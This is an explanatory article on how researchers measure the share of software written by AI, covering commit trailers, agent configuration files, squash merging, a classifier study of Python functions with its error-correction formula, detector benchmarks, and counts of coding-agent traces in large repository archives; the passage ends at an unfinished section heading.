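# How much software is written by AI, how it is measured, and why it matters

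## What counts as machine-written code

Machine-written code is code that an AI system produced, either from a written instruction or by continuing code that a person had started. These systems are large language models, which learn to predict what comes next by training on huge quantities of text and code. In 2021 such a model could finish a line or a short block. By 2026 programmers were giving models whole tasks. Published estimates of AI's share of code by then ranged from under 1% to over 90%, in large part because people were counting different things.

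Most of the public evidence comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. An open-source project is stored in a repository, which contains its files and the full record of changes to them. A program called Git usually keeps that record, and many projects host their repositories on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft. Each recorded change, called a commit, has an author, a date and a message. Git takes the author's name from the computer's settings and does not check who or what typed the code, which is a large part of why AI's share is hard to measure.

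### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Programmers use AI in three main ways. Autocomplete tools suggest the next line or block inside the editor. They became common after GitHub previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021. Chat assistants answer questions with code that the programmer copies into the editor, a practice that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Coding agents, which became common during 2025, edit files, run commands and produce whole changes from an instruction.

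*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The surrounding software sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running the tests. The software carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user, and sends back the result. This repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished. The paper also reports rapid growth in agent use on GitHub from March 2025. In surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow, the share of respondents using agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026 (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). The question covered all kinds of work, and the two surveys may have reached different sorts of people, so the figures date the change only roughly.

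Autocomplete and chat leave no trace in the commit record. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) point out in *The Ground Is Shifting* that when a developer accepts a function from Copilot and commits it, the record looks the same as if the developer had typed it by hand. Agents often make the commit themselves and often sign it. Counts that rely on public records therefore detect agents but miss nearly all of the help from autocomplete and chat, older tools that people still use.

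### From an instruction to an installed package

Suppose a user reports that a small open-source library for converting times between time zones is an hour off for one country, and the library's developer tells an agent to find the fault, fix it and add a test. That instruction is seldom saved in the repository. It is kept in a session log, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deletes after 30 days by default. If the developer instead assigns the agent a bug report on GitHub, the report serves as the instruction and anyone can read it later.

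A more durable sign is an agent configuration file in the repository, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents instructions such as how to run the tests or which naming style to follow. Such a file is evidence that somebody prepared the project for an agent, but it doesn't show which changes the agent made, or whether it made any. Developers can also leave these files out of the repository. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues estimate that 20% of the projects that have such files exclude all of them.

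Once the tests pass, the agent commits its fix. The best record of AI involvement at this point is a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message. Depending on the tool, a co-author trailer may name the machine or the person. Claude Code by default adds a "Co-Authored-By" trailer with the name of the Claude model in use, and the developer normally remains the author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits by Copilot's coding agent list Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author, and another trailer links to the session logs.

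Trailers are easy to lose. Claude Code's settings let a user replace or remove the text, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid the agent to sign commits. A developer may also commit the agent's edits by hand. Trailers can also go missing by accident. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped put a theorem from quantum computing theory into a form a computer can check. Early on, the agents ran on people's own machines, used their Git credentials and committed under their names with no trailer. Explicit marks of an agent appear on 788 of the project's 2,778 commits, or 28.4%, so the agents' true share must be higher.

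The number of trailers can also change even when programmers work the same way. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, reported that in April 2026 Microsoft turned on a Copilot co-author trailer by default in VS Code, its widely used code editor, without a release note. The feature had launched a month earlier, off by default. A change in monthly Copilot trailer counts that spring could therefore reflect the new setting, a change in how programmers worked, or both.

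Our developer could put the commit straight into the library's main version. In larger projects, developers usually open a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits that others can review before they accept (merge) it. A pull request can record an agent's involvement in several more places. The agent may open it from its own account, attach a label, work on a branch (a separate line of changes) whose name begins with "codex/" or "claude/", or add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the description. These marks do not always agree with those on the commits inside. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) reports that only 45.2% of the agent pull requests it covers contain any commit with a co-author trailer, and it treats the trailer as a noisy marker.

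When code carries no marks of AI authorship, a reviewer has only the code itself and the contributor's word. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. None of its commits carried an agent's signature, and the contributor said AI had supplied only autocompletion. The available evidence does not settle who was right. A researcher who treats unsigned commits as human would have counted the whole pull request as human work.

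People often edit an agent's code during review. A maintainer might ask for a clearer variable name in the time-zone fix, and the developer might make that change without the agent. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests were revised, with changes that included bug fixes and edits to match the project's conventions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) shows one case where developers added several commits of their own to improve what Claude Code had produced. Editing continues after the merge. Git can show which commit last changed each line in a file, so a person who re-indents an agent's line becomes its apparent author, and an agent that tidies up an old file becomes the apparent author of the human-written lines it changes.

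A project can lose the most information about authorship when it merges a pull request. An ordinary merge copies every commit in the pull request into the main history. Squash merging combines them into one new commit. This keeps the history tidy but, according to GitHub's documentation, loses information about who authored the original commits. If an agent wrote three commits and a person wrote two, the main history will contain a single commit.

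How much squashing erases depends on settings. Since 2019, GitHub has credited every commit author in the pull request as a co-author of the combined commit, according to GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019). An agent that commits from its own account can therefore still be named after the merge, but the combined commit doesn't show how much it contributed. However, GitHub's *Configuring commit squashing for pull requests* explains that a project may choose a default message containing only the pull request's title, and GitHub's *About pull request merges* notes that the person merging can edit whatever message GitHub proposes. Bock and colleagues looked at 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each and found at least one squash merge in 39% of them by October 2025, up from 18% in 2016. Their method misses projects that customise the message, so both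 numbers are probably low.

Finally, the developer publishes a new version of the library as a package, a bundle of code that other software can install by name. A package that other software needs in order to run is a dependency of that software. A calendar program that depends on the time-zone library will now run the agent's fix, perhaps without its developers ever looking at the change. The release notes may still show that an agent was involved. Since June 2026, the notes that GitHub generates can credit a change to a named person "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). The installed files usually don't show this. People who want to know a package's provenance, the record of who or what produced its code and how, have to go back to the repository, where the earlier steps may not have preserved it. Khosravani and Mockus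 (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, argue that where commits do not distinguish AI-generated from human code, users of a package have no reliable way to tell which it contains.

### What a percentage counts

Even with perfect records, anyone who wanted to state AI's share of code as a percentage would have to make three choices.

AI-authored code is code that an AI wrote, whether or not a person later edited or approved it. AI-assisted code is code that a person wrote with any amount of AI help. The boundary is blurry in practice, and some projects have tried to define it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes the rules of the picoclaw project, which asks contributors to label every pull request as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated (the AI drafted it and the contributor changed it significantly) or mostly human-written. The last label covers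 both a person who took a few suggestions from an AI and a person who took none. A survey that asks about any AI help would count only the first person, while a count of AI-authored code would probably include neither person's work.

Another choice is the unit to count, which can be lines, functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), commits, pull requests or whole projects. Larger units tend to give higher estimates, because a small AI contribution can be enough for the whole unit to count as AI-written. For example, counting every pull request opened by an agent as entirely AI work would somewhat overstate the agents' part. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 of these pull requests from four agents and found that agents authored an average of 78.8% of the commits in each one, and all of the commits in only 54.1% of them.

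Counting projects gives a much higher figure than counting commits or lines. Horikawa and colleagues collected commits made between June 2025 and August 2026 in 1,226 established GitHub projects, and found signed Claude Code commits in 906 of them, or 74%. That percentage is not typical of GitHub, since the researchers chose projects that had already received at least one pull request from an agent. In the same sample, they counted signed Claude Code commits as about 5% of all commits and 4.4% of changed lines. The share of lines is no higher than the share of commits, even though the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median unsigned one 21, because a small number of enormous changes dominate the line totals and most of those carry no agent's signature.

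The remaining choice is whether to count the code that developers added over some period (the flow) or all the code now in use (the stock). Flow is the better measure of what programmers and reviewers are currently dealing with, while stock is the better measure of what is running on people's computers. Stock changes slowly because old code stays in use for years.

The machine-written share of code can vary widely with the measure used, as a hypothetical repository shows. In one week, an agent made four of the ten commits (40%) and wrote 900 of the 1,000 new lines (90%). At the end of that week, 2,000 of the repository's 50,000 lines were machine-written (4%). All three figures are correct, so a company could report 90% and an auditor 4% on the same day.

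The same week yields other figures too. A survey of projects that use agents would count the repository as one of them. If the developers asked a chatbot for advice on three of the other six commits but typed the code themselves, AI had some part in 70% of the week's commits, although the AI-authored share is unchanged. After ten more such weeks with no deletions, 11,000 of 60,000 lines, or a little over 18%, would be machine-written, even though the flow by lines stayed at 90% throughout. The machine-written share of the stock would rise faster if agents also replaced human-written lines, because each replacement adds a machine-written line without making the repository bigger.

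Researchers use two main methods to estimate how much code in real projects is AI-written. Content-based detection examines the code itself, typically with a classifier, a model trained on examples of human and machine code to tell them apart. Trace-based detection looks for records around the code, such as accounts, trailers and configuration files. Many AI-written changes carry no such record, so this method yields a floor, an estimate that is probably below the true figure.

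The share of code written by AI matters because its growth may cause several problems. Most projects rely on people to review changes before accepting them, and agents may produce changes faster than people can review them carefully. Programmers everywhere use the same few models, so an insecure coding pattern in one model could put the same flaw into unrelated projects. AI developers train new models on public code, and as more of that code comes from earlier models, new ones may learn more from machine output and less from human work. If AI systems both write and maintain a program, people may no longer know it well enough to audit it.

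## A classifier applied to millions of Python functions

Researchers have to rely on content-based detection to count the output of autocomplete and chat. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Python functions to detect AI-written code, then ran it on code that 160,097 developers in six countries had added to open-source projects on GitHub. They estimate that AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

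*Science* published the paper in January 2026, and its abstract gives 29% as the current share. But the data end in December 2024, before coding agents became common, so the figure doesn't measure the share today.

### How the classifier works

Daniotti and colleagues took most of the human-written examples in their training set from Python functions written on GitHub in 2018, before any model could write useful code. Because programming style changes over the years, they added some later functions from the HumanEval collections of programming problems and solutions, which researchers use to test models. They used about 4,000 human-written examples in total, according to the methods appendix of their June 2025 draft.

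Examples of AI-written code were harder to get, because nobody had labelled the AI-written code on GitHub, so the researchers made their own. They asked one language model to describe each human-written function in English, covering what it did, its inputs and its outputs. For a function that converts a time from one time zone to another, the description might mention a time and two zone names. They then gave only the description to another model, which wrote a function to match. The draft lists three OpenAI models used in this process: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

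This procedure gives pairs of functions that do the same job, so the classifier has to rely on how the code is written. If the human examples had all come from web servers and the AI examples from homework exercises, it could have scored well by recognising the subject. The researchers argue that a single model that both describes and rewrites a function produces a copy too close to the original, so they used two.

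The classifier is built on GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code. GraphCodeBERT turns a function into a long list of numbers that reflects its words and symbols, its comments and the way values pass from one variable to another. Daniotti and colleagues added a layer that converts those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. They then trained the whole system on four fifths of their examples and kept the rest for testing. According to the draft, the system reads at most 512 tokens (words, symbols or fragments of them) and ignores the rest of a longer function.

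The classifier reached an ROC AUC of 0.96 on the test examples. This is the chance that, given one AI-written and one human-written function picked at random, it assigns the higher probability to the AI-written one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Classifying a single function requires a cut-off, and a lower cut-off catches more AI code but also flags more human code. The AUC doesn't determine either rate, so 0.96 does not mean the classifier is right 96% of the time. The test functions were also made in the same way as the training functions, which makes them easier to classify than code from strangers' projects.

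Many commits change only a line or two of an old function, leaving a mix of old and new work. According to the draft, the researchers classified a function only if the commit modified more than 80% of its lines. This rule would exclude a one-line repair to a time-zone function, whether an agent or a person made it, but include a newly written test function. Code outside any function doesn't count. In the published study, this left 5 million functions from 31 million commits made between the start of 2019 and the end of 2024.

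The 29% is therefore a share of newly written code, counted in functions that are new or almost wholly rewritten. The article's structured abstract describes the 29% as functions "produced with substantial AI support", which is vaguer than "written by AI" but probably more accurate, because this sort of classifier cannot detect whether somebody tidied up a model's draft before committing it.

### Who was using AI, and what changed

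The US share rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024, according to study co-author Frank Neffke in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The increase came in jumps after the preview of GitHub Copilot, the launch of ChatGPT and the arrival of GPT-4 and its competitors.

The US figure covers 100,097 developers. For the other five countries, the researchers randomly sampled 2,000 developers per year. At the end of 2024, Germany was at 24%, France at 23% and India at 20%, with Russia and China further behind. A lag in Russia and China is plausible because American AI companies block access from both countries and censorship limits local use. The researchers also warn that many Chinese programmers use a different hosting site, Gitee, which may distort the Chinese figure.

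Within the US, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced users. The study inferred gender from first names and found no difference between men and women.

To test whether developers produced more when they used more AI, the researchers compared each developer's commits per quarter with the same developer's commits in other quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Only senior developers showed a statistically significant rise, predicted at 6.2%, even though early-career developers used AI more. Developers who used more AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries.

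A 29% share and a 3.6% rise are compatible, because a function that AI writes in place of a person adds to AI's share without adding to output. The 3.6% calls for more caution than the 29%, because a developer might turn to AI in a quarter that was going to be busy anyway. The researchers concede that their design is not the best one for establishing cause and effect. As a check, they ran the same comparison on the years before AI coding tools were widespread, when any AI use the classifier reported had to be a mistake, and found no statistically significant link with output, although the closest result was right at the usual 5% threshold. Commits are also a crude measure of output, and the study did not examine code quality.

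Some articles still quote the draft's figures, a US share of 30.1% and a 2.4% rise in commits. The published figures replace them.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Daniotti and colleagues corrected the proportion of functions that the classifier flagged, because any detector misses some AI code and wrongly flags some human code, and the two kinds of error do not usually cancel out. The draft's appendix sets out the correction, which is short enough to derive here.

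Let *s* be the true share of functions that AI wrote, which is the unknown. Let *t* be the true positive rate, the share of AI-written functions that the detector flags, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of human-written functions that it wrongly flags. The flagged functions consist of correctly flagged AI code and wrongly flagged human code, so the flagged share *d* is

*d* = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

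Collecting the terms that contain *s* gives *d* − *f* = *s* × (*t* − *f*), and therefore

*s* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The researchers can observe *d* on GitHub and measure *t* and *f* on their labelled examples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector flags 32% of functions, catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 8% of human code. Then *s* is 0.24 divided by 0.82, or about 29%.

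The rates *t* and *f* come from the labelled examples, but they may differ on the code people actually write. The table keeps the flagged share at 32% and changes the two error rates.

| True situation | *d* | *t* | *f* | True AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates as measured | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 29% |
| Newer models are harder to detect | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 36% |
| Human style has drifted towards AI style | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 23% |
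| Both | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 28% |

A researcher who kept using the rates 0.90 and 0.08 would report 29% in all four cases. That estimate would be too low in the second case, too high in the third, and nearly right by luck in the fourth. More data would not help, because the error is in the assumed rates and affects every function. The study's confidence intervals are narrow, but they don't account for this kind of error.

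In practice, *t* might be lower for several reasons. The training examples are complete functions that a model wrote from a description, with no surrounding project to match. An autocomplete tool works from the programmer's own file and tends to continue in the same style, and the programmer may then edit the result. The models also keep changing, so newer output may differ from the training examples.

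Daniotti and colleagues anticipated the last of these objections and tested the classifier on code from models that came out after their data ended, and on code from real conversations with chatbots. Their replication data (2026) show that the newer models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, and that the conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The classifier still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved the results. This is decent evidence that the method can be kept up to date. It also suggests that running the original classifier on 2025 code without retraining it would underestimate AI's share. The tests don't cover editor autocomplete, which was one of the main ways people used AI during the study period.

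Retraining on new AI code helps less with the false positive rate, *f*. Measuring *f* for 2024 requires functions from that year that were certainly written by humans, and these are hard to find. Functions from 2018 are certainly human but six years out of date, and HumanEval solutions are short exercises that don't look much like working software. Programmers who read AI suggestions all day may well pick up some of the same naming and commenting habits, which would raise the flagged share even if AI use stayed the same.

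The shape of the curve is somewhat reassuring. In the draft, the estimated US share is zero in 2020, as it should be. Human habits change gradually, so drift alone would be unlikely to produce the sudden jumps just after Copilot and ChatGPT appeared. The authors also observe that 29% is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed, but I would give this less weight because the companies may be counting something else. The finding that AI use rose steeply seems secure, but it is much less certain whether the share had reached 23%, 29% or 36%.

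### Other detectors and a harder test

Researchers have tried several other ways of detecting AI-written code from the code alone. One measures how predictable the code is. A language model calculates how likely each token is, given the ones before it. Models tend to generate likely tokens, so code that is predictable throughout is more probably machine-made. Fast-DetectGPT, which was first shown to work on ordinary prose, uses this method and needs no labelled examples. Code is difficult for it because a programming language's grammar often allows only one possible next token, which a human would have to type too.

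Other detectors measure layout and structure. In *Automatic Detection of LLM-generated Code*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to write Python code from the descriptions in GitHub projects, then compared its code with the original code on 22 measures. The model's functions had fewer lines of code but more comments and blank lines. A classifier that used these measures reached an AUC of 0.82 on functions but only 0.66 on classes, which are larger units that bundle data with several functions.

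*Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result, an AUC of 0.995 on 100,000 test samples. The most useful clues were the average indentation and the proportion of blank lines. That is a little worrying, since many projects automatically re-indent every file, which could remove part of the evidence. The test samples also came from the same benchmark as the training samples.

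*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on less familiar code. The benchmark contains 2 million samples in nine programming languages, with machine-written code from 77 models. It extends the collection that Nirob and colleagues used, so much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the test conditions.

In the main test, the researchers trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++. They then tested the detectors on other languages, and on research code and general-purpose software. They scored each detector by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results for the two labels. A perfect detector scores 1. The average scores across detectors were:

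| Code in the test | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of code | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar kind of code | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of code | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of code | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.45, and the best of the trained neural detectors scored 0.34. CodeBERT, the predecessor of the model that Daniotti and colleagues used, scored 0.29. A detector can do worse than guessing if it gives almost every sample the same wrong label, and this seems to have happened to several detectors that relied on the structure of the code. They all scored 0.18, the exact score for giving every sample the rarer label. A detector that gives every sample the same label has equal values of *t* and *f*, which makes the denominator of the correction formula zero, so its flagged share can't be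 used to estimate the true share.

The best result, a score of 0.62, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. Orel and colleagues gave it no special training and asked it to reason step by step about a 5% sample of the test. Its score was better than guessing but would be a poor basis for an accusation.

Every sample that all the detectors got wrong was human code they had classified as AI code. Orel and colleagues looked through these samples and found that they were unlike the human code in the training set, but not machine-like. If the same happens elsewhere, unfamiliar code will tend to raise *f*, and an estimate that ignores this will overstate AI's share.

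Another test added two categories: mixed code, which a person wrote and a model then completed or rewrote, and disguised code, from models that researchers had prompted or trained to write like people. The best detector recognised only 39% of the mixed samples and labelled 58% of them as entirely AI-written. This error matters little in a study that counts "substantial AI support", but it would inflate a count of code that AI wrote alone. The same detector recognised 72% of the disguised samples and labelled 7% as human-written, but it gave 23% of the samples that people did write a label that implied some machine involvement. The detectors' average score fell from 0.37 to 0.12 when the samples came from sources outside the training data.

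The benchmark also shows that *t* depends on which model wrote the code. When Orel and colleagues tested how well detectors could identify the family of models behind each sample, the best one misclassified 0.6% of OpenAI's code as human, compared with 14.5% of DeepSeek's and 47.6% of StarCoder's. StarCoder is an open model trained largely on human open-source code. Daniotti and colleagues built their training examples with OpenAI models. If their classifier has a similar weakness, it would miss more AI code in places where programmers prefer other models. This could explain part of China's low share, though no one has tested it.

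The benchmark did not directly test the *Science* study's classifier, which also had an easier task. It was trained on Python and applied to Python, and most of its human examples came from GitHub projects instead of puzzles. The similarity between the training code and the code being classified matters a great deal. MBZUAI's *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, an account of earlier work by some of the same researchers, describes detectors trained on puzzles that struggled with ordinary open-source code, and the reverse. The benchmark does undermine any assumption that an AUC of 0.96 will hold for other languages, other kinds of software or later years. The same caution applies to the detector used in *AI Code in the Wild*, a study of insecure code.

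### Good averages from unreliable verdicts

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, call generated code "virtually impossible to distinguish" from human code, and study developers' own disclosures of AI use instead of trying to detect it. This need not contradict Daniotti and colleagues, because a detector can be too weak to judge a single file and still be good enough to estimate an average.

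If AI wrote 293 of 1,000 functions, a detector with the invented error rates from before (*t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.08) would flag about 263 of the AI functions and about 57 of the 707 human ones, 320 in all. The formula converts 320 back to 293, but 57 of the flagged functions, more than one in six, are human work, and the output doesn't show which ones.

The detector's flags are less reliable when AI code is rare. If AI had written only 10 of the 1,000 functions, the detector would flag 9 of them along with 79 human ones, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. The formula would still estimate the AI share at 1%, because it depends on how many functions are misclassified, not on which ones.

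To follow individual developers over time, the draft averages over eight functions at a time. With the same error rates, a developer with none of the eight functions flagged would get an estimated AI share of −10%, and one with all eight flagged would get 112%. Chance alone would typically move an estimate from eight functions by about 20 percentage points, compared with about half a point for 10,000 functions. Such noise in a measure of AI use makes its link with anything else look weaker than it is, so Daniotti and colleagues think the 3.6% rise in commits is probably an underestimate.

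A detector is least useful to a maintainer who suspects that a pull request is machine-written, because it must classify one contributor's code from an unfamiliar project, with no larger sample to average over. It would not have settled the dispute over the 95-file pull request to the media player.

Researchers will need fresh measurements of *t* and *f* to keep using this method for national averages. Coding agents have made *t* easier to measure, because the commits they sign provide a large supply of real AI-written code for testing a detector. These signatures do not help measure *f*, because code without one may still be AI-written. The human-written examples still have to come from before 2021 or from people whom researchers have watched typing.

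## A count of coding-agent traces in 180 million repositories

Trace-based detection doesn't require judging programming style, but it misses AI-written code that carries no trace. Khosravani and Mockus applied it to World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and many smaller sites. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code alone in the archive's October 2025 snapshot. Their results also show that such totals depend heavily on where researchers look.

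The study uses two other snapshots, from December 2024 and April 2026. The researchers grouped forks (copies of a repository that share its history) with the original, so that a popular project with hundreds of copies would count once. They also searched the December 2024 snapshot for traces of Claude Code, Codex and other agents that came out in 2025 and, as expected, found none.

### Four kinds of trace

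Agents that commit from their own accounts are the easiest to count. OpenHands, an open-source agent, is one, and a search for its email address in the December 2024 snapshot returned 7,972 commits.

Other agents put a standard phrase in the commit message. Replit, an online service that builds apps from written instructions, adds "Generated by Replit". The researchers found 385,668 commits with this phrase. Replit commits automatically as it generates code, so its total partly reflects how often it saves.

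Aider, another open-source agent, adds "(aider)" to the developer's own name in the author field. Its users don't share an account, so the researchers searched the archive's author names for the suffix. They found 25,215 commits by 355 developers. Only four projects contained Aider's configuration file, so a search for files would have missed nearly all of these commits.

Some tools leave a configuration file but almost no other trace. In December 2024, 92,276 projects contained Copilot's instruction file, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any mark of Copilot. At that time, Copilot worked mainly inside the editor.

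In April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit with Claude's account or signature. Developers in the remaining projects may have used Claude without recording it in a commit, or set it up and never used it. The paper compares different units when it reports that Copilot's files more than doubled, from 92,276 to 211,166. The first figure is a number of projects, and the second is a number of file occurrences, of which one project can have many.

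### What a single search misses

Claude Code sometimes appears as the author of a commit, but far more often its name is only in the message. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Anthropic's address in the author field returned 28,154 commits. Including commits with a signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. In the April 2026 snapshot, the total was 25 times the author-field count. Khosravani and Mockus say that most adoption studies rely on the agent's own account to identify its commits, a method that would have missed about 97% of those found in the October snapshot.

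The factor of 30 compares the combined count of 850,157 commits with the worse of the two searches, which found the 28,154 commits under Claude's name. Of those, 21,971 also had a signature in the message, so a search of messages alone would have missed only about 6,200 commits and found more than 99% of the total. Combining methods adds little for Claude Code once a researcher knows where to find its signature. But the right place to look differs from one agent to the next, and can change when a company updates its tool.

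The true number of Claude Code commits is unknown, because no one knows how many users turn the signature off. World of Code may also lack many signed commits. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the same Anthropic address on 20 October 2025, they got about 2.7 million matches, more than three times the World of Code total. GitHub's search totals are rough and may include false matches and repeated copies. Neither source comes close to a full count, and GitHub's total is sometimes the lower of the two. A similar search returned about 14,800 commits for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, against 215,998 in World of Code.

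### Pull requests and commits reveal different agents

Researchers can also count the pull requests that agents open. The public dataset AIDev lists 932,791 that five agents opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared these pull requests with their own commit counts, which run to the autumn of 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
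|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot's coding agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex, OpenAI's agent, opened 87% of the pull requests but is almost absent from the commits. Claude Code is common in the commits but rare in the pull requests. The commit data cover a longer period, which exaggerates this difference, but it remains when only December 2024 to July 2025 is counted. In those months, World of Code has Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev has Claude Code pull requests in 1,915. Counting only pull requests would have missed 79% of the repositories found through commits. The commit searches found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev found Codex.

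Khosravani and Mockus attribute Codex's absence from the commits to squash merging, but squashing can only remove Codex's name from commits that included it. Robbes and colleagues found about 2.3 million pull requests on GitHub with the label "codex" but only about 300 commits with Codex's email address. They also attribute Claude Code's low number of pull requests to its workflow, which did not include them until 29 September 2025, two months after AIDev's data end. A more recent count would probably find many more pull requests from Claude Code.

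The count of zero for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is mostly a result of how the search was done. Khosravani and Mockus describe checking commits for only one mark of Cursor, the suffix "[cursor]" in the author's name, and it matched nothing. Robbes and colleagues searched for the agent's email address and found about 40,700 commits.

Counting pull requests instead of commits can also change what kind of work agents appear to do. Devin leaves many of both. Among its pull requests with a standard label for the type of change, 45% add features and 27% fix faults. Among its commits, 21% add features and 46% fix faults. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that how developers deploy an agent matters more than which agent it is. They do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that one pull request can contain many commits. If an agent adds a feature and then makes three repairs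 to it in the same pull request, the work counts as one feature when measured by pull requests, but as one feature and three fixes when measured by commits.

### Checking the matches by hand

Khosravani and Mockus checked nearly 500 matches by hand to estimate precision, the share of flagged items that really come from an agent.

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% | 100% |
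| Signature in the message | 75% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | 79% | 87% |
| Configuration file | not tested | 92% |

The samples are small. The 79% comes from 38 commits, and the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 89%. Some of the false matches were people named Claude. The researchers sampled each agent separately instead of in proportion to its output, so the 75% for signatures can't be used to reduce the 850,157 by a quarter. The 92% for configuration files measures only whether the files were genuine.

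A search pattern can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. The researchers' first pattern for Replit matched only four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After checking by hand, they added a trailer that Replit writes into its commits, and the pattern matched 312,705.

The researchers also tried to separate commits that an agent made from commits where a person did the work and credited an agent. They put only seven of the 146 correctly matched signatures in the second group. They relied mostly on the commit message and the project's address, neither of which shows who wrote the code. They recommend reading these commits as "agent-touched", which is closer to AI-assisted than to AI-authored.

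### Whether the growth is real

Khosravani and Mockus found that AI's share of commits, not counting ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% to 6.7% between December 2025 and March 2026 in the 315,426 projects with at least one detected AI commit in the April 2026 snapshot. The share of all public commits must be lower, because the other projects add human commits but no detected AI ones. For example, if these projects had made half of all public commits in March, the overall share would have been about 3.4%.

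The rise is also partly due to how the group is defined. A project whose first AI commit came in March is included in the December figure with an AI share of zero. The fourfold increase therefore combines projects starting to use agents with projects using them more.

World of Code also collects recent commits late. The paper estimates that 15–46% of later commits are missing from the data behind its test of whether AI commits introduce faults, and it treats that test as its weakest evidence on code quality. Both AI and human commits appeared to fall by about half in April 2026, so the researchers stopped the series at March. Missing data would not change AI's share of commits if AI and human commits were missing at the same rate, but they may not be, because new repositories use agents most and are likely to be among the last to enter the archive.

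The counts for individual agents are harder to accept. The earlier counts run up to the October 2025 snapshot, and the later ones supposedly cover only December 2025 to April 2026.

| Agent | Up to the October 2025 snapshot | December 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 850,157 | 886,122 |
| Replit | 312,705 | 314,779 |
| Jules | 209,911 | 215,804 |
| Aider | 195,029 | 196,132 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 98,493 |

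Claude Code's first figure covers about eight months and Aider's well over a year, while the second column covers five months. Yet four agents' totals in the second column are within about 4% of their earlier totals, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the columns counted different commits. The second column may instead contain running totals that count most of the same commits again, but the published figures are not enough to tell. Khosravani and Mockus say that they compared the commits' identifiers and found no overlap, and Devin's total fell by more than half, which should not happen with a running total. However, the paper describes both columns as cumulative, and it gives the same number of Claude Code projects, 17,295, with each of the two totals.

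Copilot's coding agent, the largest in the October 2025 snapshot, does not appear in the later column, so the paper's statement that Claude Code made half of AI commits in the later period applies only to the agents it lists. If the monthly shares also leave Copilot out, they are too low.

The study's control results also look odd. The researchers checked their searches by repeatedly counting commits by Dependabot, an older program that updates dependencies automatically. They found 471,794 in the December 2024 snapshot and 475,379 in the October 2025 snapshot. They found the similarity reassuring, although an active bot should have added far more than 3,585 commits in ten months. Either the archive missed most of Dependabot's recent commits or the search matched an account that it now rarely uses.

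The contrast between commits and pull requests is far too large to be an artefact of late collection, and the October 2025 totals are still rough lower bounds. But the archive is a poor guide to how fast agent use is growing.

### Older projects and new ones

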